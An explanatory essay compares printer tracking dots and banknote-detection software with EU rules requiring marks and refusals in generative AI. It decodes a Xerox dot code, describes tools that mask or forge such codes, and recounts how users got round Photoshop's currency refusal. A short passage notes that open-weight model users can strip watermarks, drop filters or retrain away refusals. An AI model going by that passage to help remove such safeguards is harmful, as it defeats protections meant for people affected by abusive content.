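# What printer tracking dots and banknote-detection software teach about mandated AI restrictions

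## The two devices and the AI rules they are compared with

Many colour laser printers and copiers add a faint pattern of yellow dots to every page, which investigators can use to trace the page to the machine that printed it. Many copiers, scanners and image editors stop processing a picture when they detect a banknote in it. Manufacturers adopted both devices to hinder counterfeiters in the years when colour copying first became cheap.

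Governments have begun to require comparable functions in AI systems. Since 2 August 2026, providers of AI systems that generate text, images, sound or video in the European Union have had to mark the output in a form that machines can detect, according to the law firm Goodwin's briefing *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends its AI Act, also requires safeguards in systems that could foreseeably produce sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent.

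### Why cheap colour copying caused alarm

Counterfeiters once needed a printing press and the skill to run it, but colour copiers removed both requirements. *Counterfeit Deterrent Features for the Next-Generation Currency Design* (1993), a US National Research Council study of how to redesign the dollar, reports that only two companies sold colour copiers in 1985, at more than $40,000 each. Some 30,000 were in use in the United States by 1992, and by 1993 one model cost $13,500. The study's committee was more worried about personal computers. A scanner cost a few hundred dollars and a basic ink-jet printer $1,000 or less, and the owner could experiment at home.

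The sums were still small. Counterfeiters used office copiers to make $1 million in fake notes in 1990, $2 million in 1991 and $6–8 million in 1992. Professionals with lithographic presses still made about 90% of all fakes, and in 1991 the Secret Service, the US agency that polices counterfeiting, seized $87 million in fakes before they reached circulation. The growth rate caused the alarm. The National Research Council calculated that the copier total would reach $1.6–2 billion in 2000 if it kept doubling every year. Three annual figures are a thin basis for an eight-year projection, and the council's committee expected someone to act long before 2000.

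The committee also sorted the new counterfeiters into professionals, petty criminals and opportunists, and judged the opportunists the greatest threat. A professional gang gives detectives leads because it buys special supplies, involves many people and prints in bulk, while an office worker who copies a few twenties after hours gives them almost none. The first ink-jet cases fitted this pattern. Between October 1992 and June 1993 the Secret Service counted 205 apparently unrelated cases, with an average of about eleven notes each. But opportunists have little skill or determination, so even a modest obstacle in the copier might stop them.

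Copier makers, by contrast, feared that governments would restrict their machines. Drawing on a conversation with a Xerox anti-counterfeiting expert, Weinstein (1999) wrote in *IDs in Color Copies* that manufacturers began adding identifiers to stave off legislation. They had reason to worry. Armand (1995) wrote to Alan Greenspan, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, enclosing a summary of work by SSG-2, a central-bank study group. The group's steering committee, which Armand chaired, thought that a law might one day be needed to stop imports of colour copiers and scanners that lacked adequate safeguards.

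### Marking every page and refusing banknotes

*Tracking dots* are tiny yellow dots that a colour laser printer adds to a page to encode its serial number and often the date and time. The printer does not need to identify what is on the page, so it marks a birthday card the same way as a forged note. The dots do not prevent forgery, but they give police a lead that a casual counterfeiter would not otherwise leave, provided that the police have a suspect page and someone who can read the code. The National Research Council thought a low-cost chip could add such a code, and expected it to deter casual counterfeiters "once the public became aware of this capability". For years, however, most owners of these machines did not know about the dots.

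Banknote detection acts before there is a forged note to trace. The machine or program searches an image for a signal that the central bank has placed on the note, and stops or spoils the copy if it finds one. Some colour copiers react to the *EURion constellation*, a pattern of five small circles on many banknotes. For personal computers, central banks commissioned the *Counterfeit Deterrence System* (CDS), secret detection software that they supply to makers of image software and hardware. The *Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group* (CBCDG), which grew out of SSG-2 and now has 36 member central banks, is in charge of the CDS.

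### Marks, refusals and mandates

An *identifying mark* can be traced to a particular device, account or person. Car number plates and tracking dots are examples. A *category mark* shows only what kind of thing an item is, like the "contains nuts" label on a chocolate bar or a "made by AI" label. The two serve different people. A number plate helps the police find a driver who has fled, while a nut label helps a shopper with an allergy. Only an identifying mark carries the risk of exposing the person who made the item.

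A *built-in refusal* is a function that stops a product from carrying out a class of requests, whatever the user intends. For example, a switch stops a microwave oven from starting while its door is open. Similarly, a banknote detector in a copier blocks a teacher preparing a lesson on money just as it blocks a forger.

Machines can recognise an object much more easily when it is a *marked target*, meaning that its issuer has added a signal for them to detect. When a shop fixes a security tag to a coat, for example, the gate at the exit responds to the tag and needs no information about what coats look like. Early banknote detectors lacked this advantage and relied on a limited number of note designs held in memory. The National Research Council recommended that issuers instead develop one distinctive feature with a strong signal and put it on all currency, possibly together with other countries.

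A *mandate* is a legal duty on makers or providers to build in a mark or a refusal, just as the law requires carmakers to fit seat belts. An arrangement that companies join by agreement is not a mandate, even if they join because they expect a law if they refuse. Weinstein found the copier industry in this position in 1999. No US law required identifiers, but manufacturers had the clear impression that one would follow at once if they left them out.

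Marks and refusals are both open to *function creep*, the use of a system for purposes other than the one that justified it. Weinstein warned of this, calling it "technology creep", and gave automated toll collection as an earlier example.

### Generative models, their marks and their refusals

A *generative model* is a computer program that produces new text, images, sound or video in response to a request, called a prompt. Its developers start with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A training program changes these numbers over many rounds until the model's output resembles the examples in an enormous collection. The developers do not write rules for what a cat looks like or how a letter of complaint begins. A language model typically writes by computing the probability of each possible next word fragment, picking one, and repeating.

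A provider, the company that puts the system on the market, can mark AI output with a visible label. It can also attach *provenance metadata*, which records the content's origin in the file, often under a cryptographic signature. This metadata can be stripped from the file, and a screenshot doesn't copy it. A *watermark* is harder to remove because it is a signal in the content itself, hard to notice but readable by a detector. In an image, it may consist of slight changes to many pixels. In text, the provider can use a secret rule to make some word fragments more likely to be chosen, and a detector that has the rule checks whether a passage follows it more often than would be expected by chance.

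With any of these techniques, the mark may or may not identify someone. A watermark can encode "AI-generated" or an account number. Copier makers could likewise have designed yellow dots that meant only "colour copy".

A *model refusal* is a refusal built into a generative model. Developers produce it by training the model on examples of declining forbidden requests and by adding separate filters that check the prompt and the output. The European Union lists refusal training, prompt guardrails and content filters among the safeguards that providers could use against the prohibited sexual images.

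These filters have a harder task than a banknote detector. A photograph of a woman doesn't show whether she has agreed to an undressed version of it, and the EU rule does not ban that version if she consents, nor does it ban nude art that is not realistic. The provider has to judge an open-ended range of requests from their content and context. The filter will miss some forbidden requests and will also produce *false blocks*, which are refusals of lawful requests mistaken for forbidden ones.

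How much control the provider keeps depends on where the model runs. A *hosted* model stays on the provider's servers, and people use it through a website or an app. Every prompt and answer passes through those servers, so the provider can add a watermark after the model has finished, tighten a filter quickly, keep logs and close accounts. An *open-weight* model has parameters that anyone can download, run and alter. The provider sees none of the prompts people type into their own copies and cannot recall those copies. A user with some skill can delete the code that adds a watermark, leave out the filters, or retrain the model on examples of complying with requests it would otherwise refuse.

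The EU regulation makes some allowance for this. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the legal text, suggest that providers with effective control over a system could track and report misuse. They also call only for corrective measures that are reasonable given how the provider released the system, for example as open source.

A colour copier falls between the two. Its maker cannot watch what the owner copies, but the marking and detection functions are built into the machine, and the owner needs some knowledge of electronics to remove them. How well this protects the functions was uncertain from the start. The National Research Council argued for embedded serial numbers on the assumption that the circuit would be tamper-proof, and it thought that users skilled in electronics could probably get around the banknote detectors of the day.

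### From the mid-1980s to December 2026

- **Mid-1980s.** Fuji-Xerox, a Japanese joint venture, begins to program its colour machines to print the dots. The date comes from Peter Crean, a retired Xerox researcher, in Quartz's *Computer printers have been quietly embedding tracking codes in documents for decades* (2017). A forensic paper, *Class Characteristics of Counterfeit Protection System Codes of Color Laser Copiers* (2001), points to a slightly later start, since it ties the codes to the better copiers of the late 1980s.
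- **January 1993.** The central banks of the Group of Ten (G10), a club of large economies, form SSG-2 with European banknote printers and Australia. An industry-wide tracing scheme seems to start the same year, according to *Tracking dots in printers*, a history drawn from government documents.
- **October 1993.** A mailing-list post, *Canon copiers* (1993), relays a dealer's statement that all Canon colour copiers mark their output with a serial number. This is hearsay, but it shows that an outsider could learn of the codes by telephoning a shop.
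- **July 1995.** Armand reports that the tracing system is already working, and that new copiers could recognise a common mark on banknotes from August 1996.
- **May 2000.** The G10 governors authorise work on a system against counterfeiting with personal computers, as the Bank for International Settlements' *Press release by the Chairman of the Governors* (2000) records.
- **March 2004.** The G10 governors take note of progress on the CDS, which, the CBCDG announces, several leading hardware and software makers have adopted voluntarily.
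- **October 2005.** The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, announces that it has decoded one version of the dots, according to *Advocates crack printer identifier code* (2005).
- **1 August 2024.** The EU's AI Act enters into force, with staggered dates for its various duties.
- **2 August 2026.** The marking duty begins for new generative systems. Providers need not go back and mark content that was already in circulation, as COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), another law firm's summary, explains.
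- **2 December 2026.** The duty reaches generative systems that were on the market before August. The bans on AI systems for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material apply from the same day, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

### The question

Several unusual conditions held for the copier devices at the same time. In 1995, by Armand's account, the members of a single Japanese trade association made all the world's colour copiers, so the central banks could negotiate with one body. The central banks also issued the banknotes they wanted to protect and could print a signal on them. Owners could not easily alter their machines, few knew what the machines did, and the counterfeiters who caused the most concern were amateurs. By contrast, generative models come from many developers in several countries, and some publish their models'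 weights.

Which features of the old cases produced their results, and do the AI cases share them? Marks and refusals need separate answers, because a signal on the banknote may explain why a copier can recognise money but has no bearing on tracking dots, which printers add to a page whatever it shows.

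## How printer tracking dots identify a machine

Every printer leaves accidental traces on paper, such as slight variations in the shapes of letters. *Forensic Analysis and Anonymisation of Printed Documents* (Richter, Escher and colleagues, 2018) reports that these traces usually reveal only the printer's model. Tracking dots identify the individual machine because they are designed to encode its serial number.

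The dots are about a tenth of a millimetre wide and about a millimetre apart, according to ScienceBlogs' *News about the yellow dots on laser printouts*. Colour laser printers print them in yellow toner, which contrasts less with white paper than cyan, magenta or black. The dots look black under blue light because yellow toner absorbs blue while the paper reflects it, so a pocket torch with a blue LED and a magnifying glass are enough to find them. An ordinary colour scanner also works, because it records blue separately from red and green.

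The printer repeats the same small block of dots across the whole sheet, about 150 times on an A4 page, so an examiner can read the code from a torn scrap or from a page where text covers many of the dots. Schoen (2007), in *Decoding Identifying Printer Information*, pointed out that the block is small enough to fit several times on a banknote. Colour laser printers usually leave the dots out when they print in black and white, and Schoen found no code of this kind on pages from inkjet printers.

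The printer adds the dots, so they are not in the document file. A chip near the laser inserts them about 20 billionths of a second before printing, as Peter Crean of Xerox explained in *Colour laser printer technology used to track documents*, IT World Canada's reprint of a 2004 article from PC World magazine. The article warned that owners who tried to disable the chip would probably just break the printer.

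### Reading one Xerox page

The best-understood code comes from Xerox's DocuColor machines, which many copy shops used. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) decoded it in 2005, and its *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide* explains how to read it. The code is a grid of 15 columns and 8 rows, about an inch wide and half an inch high. Each of its 120 positions either has a dot or is blank.

The top row and the leftmost column only catch reading errors. The other seven rows stand for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, from top to bottom. To read a column, one adds up the values of the rows where it has a dot. The total can be anything from 0 to 127, so a column can hold any two-digit number.

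EFF published a sample from a DocuColor 12 at a FedEx Kinko's copy shop in San Francisco. It did so before it could read the pattern, and it warned that the values might be encrypted. They were not. The rules in the later guide give these results:

| Column | Rows with a dot | Total | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32, 16, 2 | 50 | Minute |
| 5 | 8, 4 | 12 | Hour |
| 6 | 16, 4, 1 | 21 | Day |
| 7 | 4, 2 | 6 | Month |
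| 8 | 4, 1 | 5 | Year (2005) |
| 14 | 16, 4, 1 | 21 | Serial number, digits 1–2 |
| 13 | 4, 1 | 5 | Serial number, digits 3–4 |
| 12 | 16, 8, 4 | 28 | Serial number, digits 5–6 |
| 11 | 32, 16, 8, 1 | 57 | Serial number, digits 7–8 |

The shop printed the page at 12:50 on 21 June 2005 by the machine's clock, on the printer with serial number 21052857. Some DocuColor machines may use only columns 13, 12 and 11 for the serial number, in which case it would be 052857.

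Columns 3, 4 and 9 contain only check dots in the sample, and the meaning of column 15 is unknown. Column 10 has a dot in all seven rows. Researchers long thought it separated the serial number from the date. ScienceBlogs reported that Peter Buck, a Dutch researcher, found in 2018 that the column is full when the machine prints a page from a computer and empty when it copies one. The sample fits this finding, since EFF had printed its test sheets.

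The error check is a *parity* check, which depends on whether a count is odd or even. Every column must contain an odd number of dots, so if the seven lower positions of a column contain an even number, the printer adds a dot in the top row. Dots in the leftmost column likewise make the count odd in every row except the top one.

If a printed character covers the lowest of the three dots in column 2, the minute reads 48 instead of 50. Column 2 and the row that stands for 2 then each have an even number of dots, which shows that both are faulty. The missing dot belongs where they cross, so the examiner can restore it. If several dots are unreadable, the examiner can check another copy of the block elsewhere on the page.

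Other manufacturers use other codes. Schoen noticed that Dell's was the Xerox grid rotated 90 degrees, while Canon's dots looked chaotic and seemed to form diagonal bands. He suspected the codes came from the companies that make the imaging parts, which would explain why different brands share them.

Some printers don't include a date in their dots, and many of these print the same pattern on every page. An examiner who has such a printer can print a new page and compare its pattern with the one on the suspect page. This can link the suspect page to the printer even if nobody outside the manufacturer can decode the pattern.

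### From a serial number to a person

The dots contain no name. To get from the code to a person, investigators need records that other people keep.

In the United States, counterfeiting cases went to the Secret Service. Lorelei Pagano, one of its counterfeiting specialists, told PC World that the agency worked out the printer's brand and serial number and then contacted the manufacturer. Police elsewhere could use a program called BITMAP, but according to *Tracking dots in printers*, it identified only the manufacturer, so they still had to ask the company which machine it was.

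The manufacturer then searches its records. Xerox had a customer database and shared the information with the government, IT World Canada reported. When a manufacturer sells through dealers, its records may end at the first dealer, and the police then have to trace the machine from one seller to the next. Retailers may be able to help. The British online shop dabs.com did not know that printers marked their pages, but it tracked its stock by serial number and told Pinsent Masons, a law firm that publishes technology news, that it could trace a delivery address if required.

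A tracking code can lead police to a printer without revealing who bought it, as happened in a Dutch investigation in 2004. The railway police suspected a gang of forging train tickets on a large scale. According to an article reposted in *Police can now trace printed materials* (John, 2005), the code on the tickets led them to a particular printer and then to a large distributor. Two officers visited the distributor and asked who had bought the machine, but its records showed only that the printer had arrived in a batch of about a hundred. The police left with the sales information for the whole batch and were still looking for the buyer when the article appeared.

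A cash sale would have been worse for them, since the shop might have no record of the buyer. If a printer is second-hand, the manufacturer's database may lead to the first owner, who may not remember, years later, who took it. A warranty registration or service contract can identify the new owner, but only if they have one.

Even perfect sales records identify only the printer's buyer, who may not be the person who printed the page. The serial number in EFF's sample leads to a copy shop, where anyone could walk in and print. The time is more useful there, because the shop can check its till receipts or camera recordings for 12:50 on 21 June. In an office with a shared printer, investigators can check the time against the printer's log or ask who was in the building. If the printer records no date, they would have only a list of everyone who had access to it.

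### How the code became public

A few outsiders had known about the dots since at least 1993, when a Canon dealer confirmed them by telephone, but most people could first read about them when the journalist Wilbert de Vries reported the Dutch ticket case in October 2004. A spokesman for the national police told him the method had "proven to be successful in the past" but would not say in which cases. On 27 October, members of the Dutch parliament demanded that the economics minister publish a list of the manufacturers involved and explain the secrecy, according to EDRi's *Secret code added to most colour prints*.

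PC World's article quoting Crean and Pagano followed on 22 November. Crean confirmed that Xerox's laser printers and copiers put their serial numbers on every printout, and compared the dots to a licence plate. He also explained how to look for them with a blue LED and a magnifier. Neither he nor Pagano would estimate how many machines had the feature, though both called it commonplace among the major manufacturers.

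The article prompted EFF to investigate. EFF designed eight test sheets, including a plain white one, a page of text and a chequerboard, and asked supporters around the world to print them and post the results. Schoen said in Tom's Hardware's *Electronic Frontier Foundation decodes printer tracking dots* that EFF received several hundred sets from about 100 printer models. The team photographed the dots with a $60 children's microscope and at first compared every page by eye. Two volunteers, Patrick Murphy and Joel Alwen, then began typing the patterns into text files to make them easier to compare.

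The team also printed the same page repeatedly on one machine. Since the printer and the document stayed the same, time was the obvious explanation for any change in the dots. Schoen saw that the right-hand part of the grid stayed fixed while other parts changed step by step. The fixed part turned out to hold the serial number, and the changing parts held the date and time. Schoen had expected only serial and model numbers and was surprised to find the time recorded to the minute.

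Once the printouts had arrived, the team decoded the dots in about a week for less than $1,000. EFF's *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print*, which announced the result in October 2005, noted that Xerox had indicated that only the Secret Service could read the code. For the DocuColor, this had been true only because nobody else had tried hard enough. The code had no secret key, so anyone who understood the layout could read every page from those machines, including pages printed years earlier. EFF put a free decoder on its website.

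At that stage the team had broken only the DocuColor code. By 2007 volunteers had partly decoded the version on Epson and Konica Minolta printers, and Schoen had analysed the structure of Hewlett-Packard's. They still had not decoded Canon's or several others.

### The Dresden study

In 2018 Richter and colleagues, computer scientists at the Technical University of Dresden in Germany, published a much broader survey. According to TU Dresden's *Yellow dots identify printers* (2018), they examined 1,286 pages from 141 printers, covering 106 models by 18 manufacturers. They identified four encoding schemes.

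The Register's *German researchers defeat printers' doc-tracking dots* (2018) reported that the schemes hold 48, 64, 69 and 98 bits, or yes-or-no positions. It described all four as new, but the researchers' abstract mentions only one new pattern. The 98-bit scheme is also the same size as the DocuColor grid, which has 14 columns of seven positions when its check dots are excluded. Even 48 bits allow about 280 trillion combinations, which is plenty for serial numbers.

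A computer that reads such codes must first separate the dots from everything else on the page, then work out the size of the repeating block. In an earlier German project, described in *Automatic Counterfeit Protection System Code Classification*, van Beusekom, Schreyer and Breuel started with the blue channel of a scan and discarded every mark too large to be a tracking dot. Their program then picked a small cluster of dots and searched for the same cluster elsewhere on the page. The distance between matches gave the height and width of the block, which differ from one group of printers to another.

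This program got both measurements right on 57 of 67 test pages, or 85%. Worn printers caused errors by scattering specks of toner, and some machines left few dots to analyze because they printed them only around the printed areas. The program also identified only the type of pattern and did not decode the information in the dots.

The Dresden researchers' software, deda, extracts the dots from a scan, recognises which of the known schemes the printer used, and decodes the contents. In *Tracing Paper*, Mitch Anzuoni, who runs a small press in New York, describes trying it on two of the press's Xerox printouts. The program found nothing on either page, although an ultraviolet light showed dots on at least one. Two pages are too few to estimate an error rate, but the result shows that some printers used a code the software did not cover, or used a known one in a way that it missed.

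The software can also mask the code by adding yellow dots to a document so that the printed page no longer yields a meaningful serial number or date. Schoen had doubted in 2007 that a decoy pattern would work, partly because it was hard to know where on the page the printer would put its own dots. The Dresden team could solve this problem for the schemes it had decoded. A user whose printer has an unknown scheme has less assurance that the masking worked, because the software cannot check whether the original code is still readable.

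Anzuoni also used deda to create new patterns, a feature its developers had included. If anyone can print a chosen code, a court can no longer assume, without other supporting evidence, that a page whose dots encode a printer's serial number came from that printer.

Buck (2018) partly explained a code that Hewlett-Packard, Kyocera, Lexmark and Ricoh share. In *The Interpretation of Yellow Dots Grids Made by Ricoh Xerographic Printers*, Naiba (2023) reported that examiners can establish a Ricoh machine's serial number from its dots.

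### Why EFF stopped listing printers

For years EFF also kept a public list, *list printers which do or do not display tracking dots*, to help people choose a machine. It covers well over a hundred models, from high-volume copiers to cheap desktop printers. EFF found no yellow dots on any of the Samsung models it tested, or on most of the Oki and Xerox Phaser models.

A "no" meant only that nobody had seen yellow dots, so the printer could still be marking its pages in another way. The Dresden team's results also differed from EFF's in places. The Register reported that the team found no codes on Brother printers, but EFF's list shows dots for both Brother models it includes.

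In 2015 EFF warned that government documents it had obtained suggested that all the major manufacturers had secretly agreed to make their output traceable. EFF did not know whether this was correct, but advised readers to assume that every modern colour laser printer links its pages to its serial number. In 2017 it wrote that all recent commercial models, including those it had listed as free of yellow dots, probably print some kind of tracking code, "not necessarily using yellow dots".

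EFF no longer updates the list. It does not explain why, but its warnings point fairly clearly to a concern that a buyer who relied on a "no" might feel safe with a printer that used a different mark. The advice is cautious and is supported by less evidence than the decoding work. EFF noted that other techniques for marking pages exist, but it did not know how to tell whether a particular printer used them.

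### Dating Pokémon cards with the dots

A group of card collectors discovered that the yellow dots were still in use in 2024. That year, auction houses sold hundreds of cards described as prototypes and test versions of the Pokémon trading card game from the mid-1990s. CGC, a company that authenticates and grades collectibles, had verified them with help from one of the game's original developers. Some sold for as much as $55,000, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Millions of dollars of prototype Pokémon cards may have been fake*.

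In January 2025 a collector posting as pfm, who had bought some of the cards, published an analysis titled *Many of the Pokemon playtest cards were likely printed in 2024*. High-resolution scans showed yellow dots in the 15-by-8 grid that EFF had decoded twenty years earlier. On many of the cards, the dots encoded the same printer serial number and the year 2024. The dots were also visible in some already public pictures, so other collectors could check the result without handling a card.

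On one card, column 8 had dots in the rows for 16 and 8, which add up to 24, for the year 2024. Cardlines, a site for card collectors, explained that the full date was 29 June 2024. CGC had published its article about the cards on 1 June, so this card was apparently printed after the article appeared. A printer's clock can be wrong, but it seems unlikely that a machine in 1996 would have been set 28 years ahead. According to Kotaku's *Vintage Pokémon Card Collecting World Rocked By A Possible Flood Of Fakes*, pfm told other collectors, "I will lose thousands." CGC later asked owners to return the cards for investigation.

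The dots were not conclusive for every card. The thread at first described the earliest type, the "alpha" prototypes, as having no dots because they were in black and white. A later post reported a different dot pattern on alpha prototypes and matched it to one Buck had catalogued in 2018. Such a match can help narrow down the type of printer, but it does not by itself date the card.

The case also casts doubt on Anzuoni's statement that Xerox had abandoned its original grid and made EFF's decoder obsolete. At least one printer still produced a grid in 2024 that the decoder could read. The collectors did not need help from a manufacturer or the police, because they wanted to know when the cards were printed and the page contained the date. Finding the name of the printer's owner would have required sales records.

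## How copiers and image software recognise and refuse banknotes

A printer can put tracking dots on every page, but a machine that refuses banknotes has to distinguish them from everything else people copy, at any angle and within seconds. Many colour copiers search for a pattern of circles called the EURion constellation, while Photoshop and other programs for personal computers contain the Counterfeit Deterrence System (CDS), which responds to a different signal. People often confuse the two. When the CDS came to light in 2004, even researchers at first assumed that it searched for the circles.

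### Why Omron wanted one mark on every banknote

Katoh, Ohmae and colleagues (1998) described the weaknesses of early banknote detectors in *Image processing device and method for identifying an input image*, a US patent for the Japanese electronics company Omron. One such detector worked only in copiers that scanned each page four times. On the first scan it found the rough position of the note's paper watermark. On the second it found the note's edges and two of its corners, and used them to calculate the note's angle on the glass. On the third it checked for a red seal where that note should have one. If it found the seal, the copier blacked out the copy or stopped.

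Every step relied on facts about one particular note design, and a folded corner could make the calculation fail. Each extra design took up more memory, and when a central bank issued a new note, someone had to choose its distinguishing features and load them into machines that customers had already bought.

Katoh and colleagues proposed changing the documents instead. If every issuer printed the same small pattern on its notes, a copier would need to store only that pattern and could recognise notes designed long after it left the factory. The inventors wanted a pattern that almost never occurs on ordinary documents, to keep false alarms rare, and that uninformed people would struggle to spot, so that few would tamper with it. In one version, identical marks lie along the outline of a shape, with another mark in its centre and decoy marks around them. The European version, *Image processing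 device for identifying an input image, and copier including same* (2002), goes back to Japanese applications from January 1994. That fits Armand's statement that new copiers could recognise a common mark from August 1996.

A second Omron patent, *Image processing method and device and scanner and printer equipped with same* (Sonoda, Akagi and colleagues, 2000), comes closer to the pattern on today's notes. It describes a device that searches for small yellow marks which, like tracking dots, are faint to the eye but dark in the blue part of a scan. The device uses the blue signal to find marks of the right shape, uses all three colour signals to confirm that they are yellow, and keeps only the pixels that pass both tests. It then compares the positions of the marks with a stored arrangement.

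### Five circles on a blank sheet

Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, discovered the pattern in early 2002 while experimenting with a Xerox colour copier that refused to copy banknotes. *The EURion Constellation* (Kuhn, 2002) describes five circles, each a millimetre across, usually yellow but often green or orange. The name combines Orion, the constellation they resemble, with EUR, the euro's currency code. According to The Kopi's *Singapore's Money Symbol* (2019), Kuhn's machine recognised the circles only when he drew them with a coloured pen.

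Banknote designers work the circles into the picture. On the £20 note of the time, they were part of musical notation, and on euro notes they sit among the stars. On the $20 note that was new in 2004, they are the zeros of small yellow 20s scattered across the background.

Kuhn thought that a copier could find the circles with a *matched filter*, a small template that a program slides across the image, calculating at each position how closely the image resembles it. The program then checks whether any five of the places where there is probably a circle have the right arrangement. Five points have ten distances between them, and turning the note on the glass doesn't change these distances. Specks on an ordinary page are very unlikely to match all ten by accident.

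The circles alone are enough to trigger detection in at least some machines. Clayton (2004), in *Security clampdown on the home PC banknote forgers*, reported that one copier treated an otherwise blank sheet with five circles on it as currency. Nieves, Ruiz-Agundez and Bringas (2010), in *Recognition of Secret Banknote Patterns*, tested the number, angle, colour, size and completeness of these five-circle constellations. A single constellation at any angle stopped the copy, but only if all five circles were present, in green, orange or yellow, and exactly the right size. They also reported that some devices did not respond to the pattern at all.

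The fixed size suits a copier, which scans paper at a known scale. Detection is harder in an image file, because someone may have resized the picture, and the program cannot reliably determine how many pixels make a millimetre. This may be one reason the central banks adopted another method for personal computers.

### The closed module in image software

Digimarc, an American company that specialises in digital watermarks, developed the CDS. Its *Counterfeit Deterrence System Development and License Agreement*, a contract with the Bank for International Settlements, describes the CDS as an improvement to the company's existing copyright-protection system. The public copy omits most of the technical detail, but its partial definition of a digital watermark mentions "generally imperceptible changes" and slight local alterations to a printed document. Currency News, a trade publication, reports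 that the watermark is in the banknote's artwork. The CDS therefore also depends on a signal that the central bank adds, but this signal is much harder to see than five circles.

Central banks gave manufacturers the software for free as a compiled module, which a computer can run but a person cannot easily read. *The Convergence of Anti-Counterfeiting and Computer Security* (Murdoch and Laurie, 2004) listed Adobe Photoshop, Jasc's Paint Shop Pro, Hewlett-Packard printer drivers and Canon scanner software among the products that contained it. Adobe did not know how the detection worked. Techdirt's *Image Software Currency Detector Pretty Much Useless* called it disturbing that a company would add code it did not understand to its product without telling customers.

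The software recognises only some money. In an explanation for the public, the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group's *CDS*, the banks say that the system blocks the image of a "protected banknote". A writer for the magazine Network World found out what this meant in practice by scanning all the money in the house and opening the scans in Photoshop CS. Homren (2004), in *Anti-Counterfeiting Software*, quoted the results:

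| Currency | Refused | Opened |
|---|---|---|
| US dollar | New $20 | $1, $10, $50, $100 and old $20 |
| Euro | €10, €20 | – |
| Canadian dollar | $20, $50, $100 | – |
| Pound sterling | £20 | £5, £10 |

The program detects an added signal, which the old $20 note presumably lacked, so it accepted a note that anyone can recognise as money. Only notes from the redesign onwards carry the signal, so the detector does not protect earlier notes still in circulation.

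### How Photoshop users found out

Adobe released Photoshop CS, a new version of the best-known image editor, in the autumn of 2003. The central banks had asked Adobe not to publicise the program's banknote detector, according to Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004), and Adobe complied. Customers discovered the detector when the program would not open their scans of banknotes.

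Complaints on Adobe's forum that Photoshop CS blocked images of banknotes reached Slashdot, a technology news site, by 8 January 2004. This prompted Larmon (2004) to ask other photographers whether the story was true, in *Photoshop CS Adds Banknote Image Detection, Blocking?* One replied that there was "no truth in that", having scanned a new $20 note and opened it without trouble. Adobe confirmed the story to the Associated Press on 9 January, and McCullagh (2004) forwarded the AP's report to a mailing list in *Adobe bows to gvt pressure, includes banknote detection in Photoshop*. Adobe's spokesman told Route Fifty that other software companies had done the same before Adobe. Paint Shop Pro 8 already blocked banknotes.

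People found ways round the refusal almost at once. By 14 January, Wired's *Currency Detector Easy to Defeat* (2004) had reported that a digital artist and an advertising creative director had each got a banknote into Photoshop CS by handling it in another program first. Neither needed any technical skill. Kevin Connor, a product manager at Adobe, admitted that the protection was "probably not bulletproof" and that there would probably always be such workarounds. He said that trying to make it bulletproof would disrupt customers' work.

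### Murdoch's experiments

Steven Murdoch, a security researcher at Cambridge, could not read the detector's rules, so he wrote programs to generate altered images and record which ones it refused. In *Software Detection of Currency* (2004), he first tested whether the software relied on Kuhn's circles.

| Test image | Constellation present? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a £10 note with every known constellation | Yes | Opened |
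| The same part with one more column of pixels | Yes | Refused |
| The wider part with the constellations blanked out | No | Refused |
| Piece of a new $20 note with a black border | No | Refused |
| The same piece without the border | No | Opened |
| The bordered piece, tiled | No | Opened |

The software opened a £10 image that had the constellation and refused other images that did not, so the constellation was neither sufficient nor necessary to trigger a refusal. A single column of pixels can hold very little of a note's design, so the first £10 image probably fell just short of whatever score the detector required. Network World had opened an image of a £10 note, but Murdoch's tests suggest that a small difference between two scans can change the result.

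The $20 images show that the detector did not look only at an image's *histogram*, a count of how many pixels have each colour. The tiled image opened even though it had the same histogram as the refused one. Some people had also suspected that detectors used histograms, which change when a black border is removed.

Photoshop CS and Paint Shop Pro gave the same results in these borderline cases, which suggested that they contained the same code. Murdoch also found DMRC, Digimarc's stock symbol, in the software. News reports later confirmed that Digimarc had written the code.

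He then measured how small a piece of a note the software would still refuse. His program took square crops from points 500 pixels apart on a scan of a £20 note, which was 3,524 pixels wide and 1,906 high, and looked for the smallest crop at each point that the software refused. The three smallest were 319, 320 and 362 pixels across. A 320-pixel square is about an eleventh as wide as the note and covers about 1.5% of its area. The three squares lay in different parts of the note, so the signal could not have been in just one spot, but it was not equally strong everywhere.

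Murdoch and the programmer Ben Laurie later found that many of the strongest regions resembled *screen angle modulation*, a security-printing technique in which the designer varies the angle of lines too fine for the eye to separate. A scanner samples these lines imperfectly and produces visible ripples.

They also ran the software under a debugger, a tool that shows a program's intermediate calculations. The module split the image into segments, sharpened them and converted them into frequencies, which describe how quickly light and dark alternate in each direction. It then compared each value with the average of its neighbours, so that a weak regular pattern could stand out from the surrounding picture. A later step used log-polar coordinates, in which turning or enlarging a pattern only shifts it. Engineers often use these coordinates to find a watermark in an image of unknown angle and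 scale.

Murdoch tested the limits of that tolerance by running an image of part of a £20 note through Checkmark, a watermark-testing program that compressed, blurred, rotated, stretched and warped it by increasing amounts. Each kind of distortion eventually stopped the detection software from recognising the note.

Murdoch deliberately tried to make the software refuse an image that did not come from a banknote, but he never succeeded. This is good evidence that such false positives were rare.

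The last clue was how long the software took to decide. It quickly opened ordinary pictures and refused unaltered banknotes, but took a few extra seconds to open or refuse borderline images. Murdoch inferred that the detector applied a series of tests, each adding to a score. The software refused an image if the score passed an upper limit and opened it if the score dropped below a lower one. Only images between the two limits went on to the next test, which was slower and presumably more accurate. Almost every picture people open has nothing to do with money, so under this design most users would never notice the check.

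### Why Adobe preferred to miss some notes

Murdoch concluded that the detector was "optimised to err on the side of false negatives", meaning that it was designed to miss some banknotes rather than block other pictures. Adobe was partly responsible, having rejected earlier versions from the central banks because they produced too many false positives, according to a company statement that Murdoch cited. Connor told Wired that he did not want a customer to be told that "a picture of someone's grandmother is a $20 bill", and that earlier versions had also slowed Photoshop down too much.

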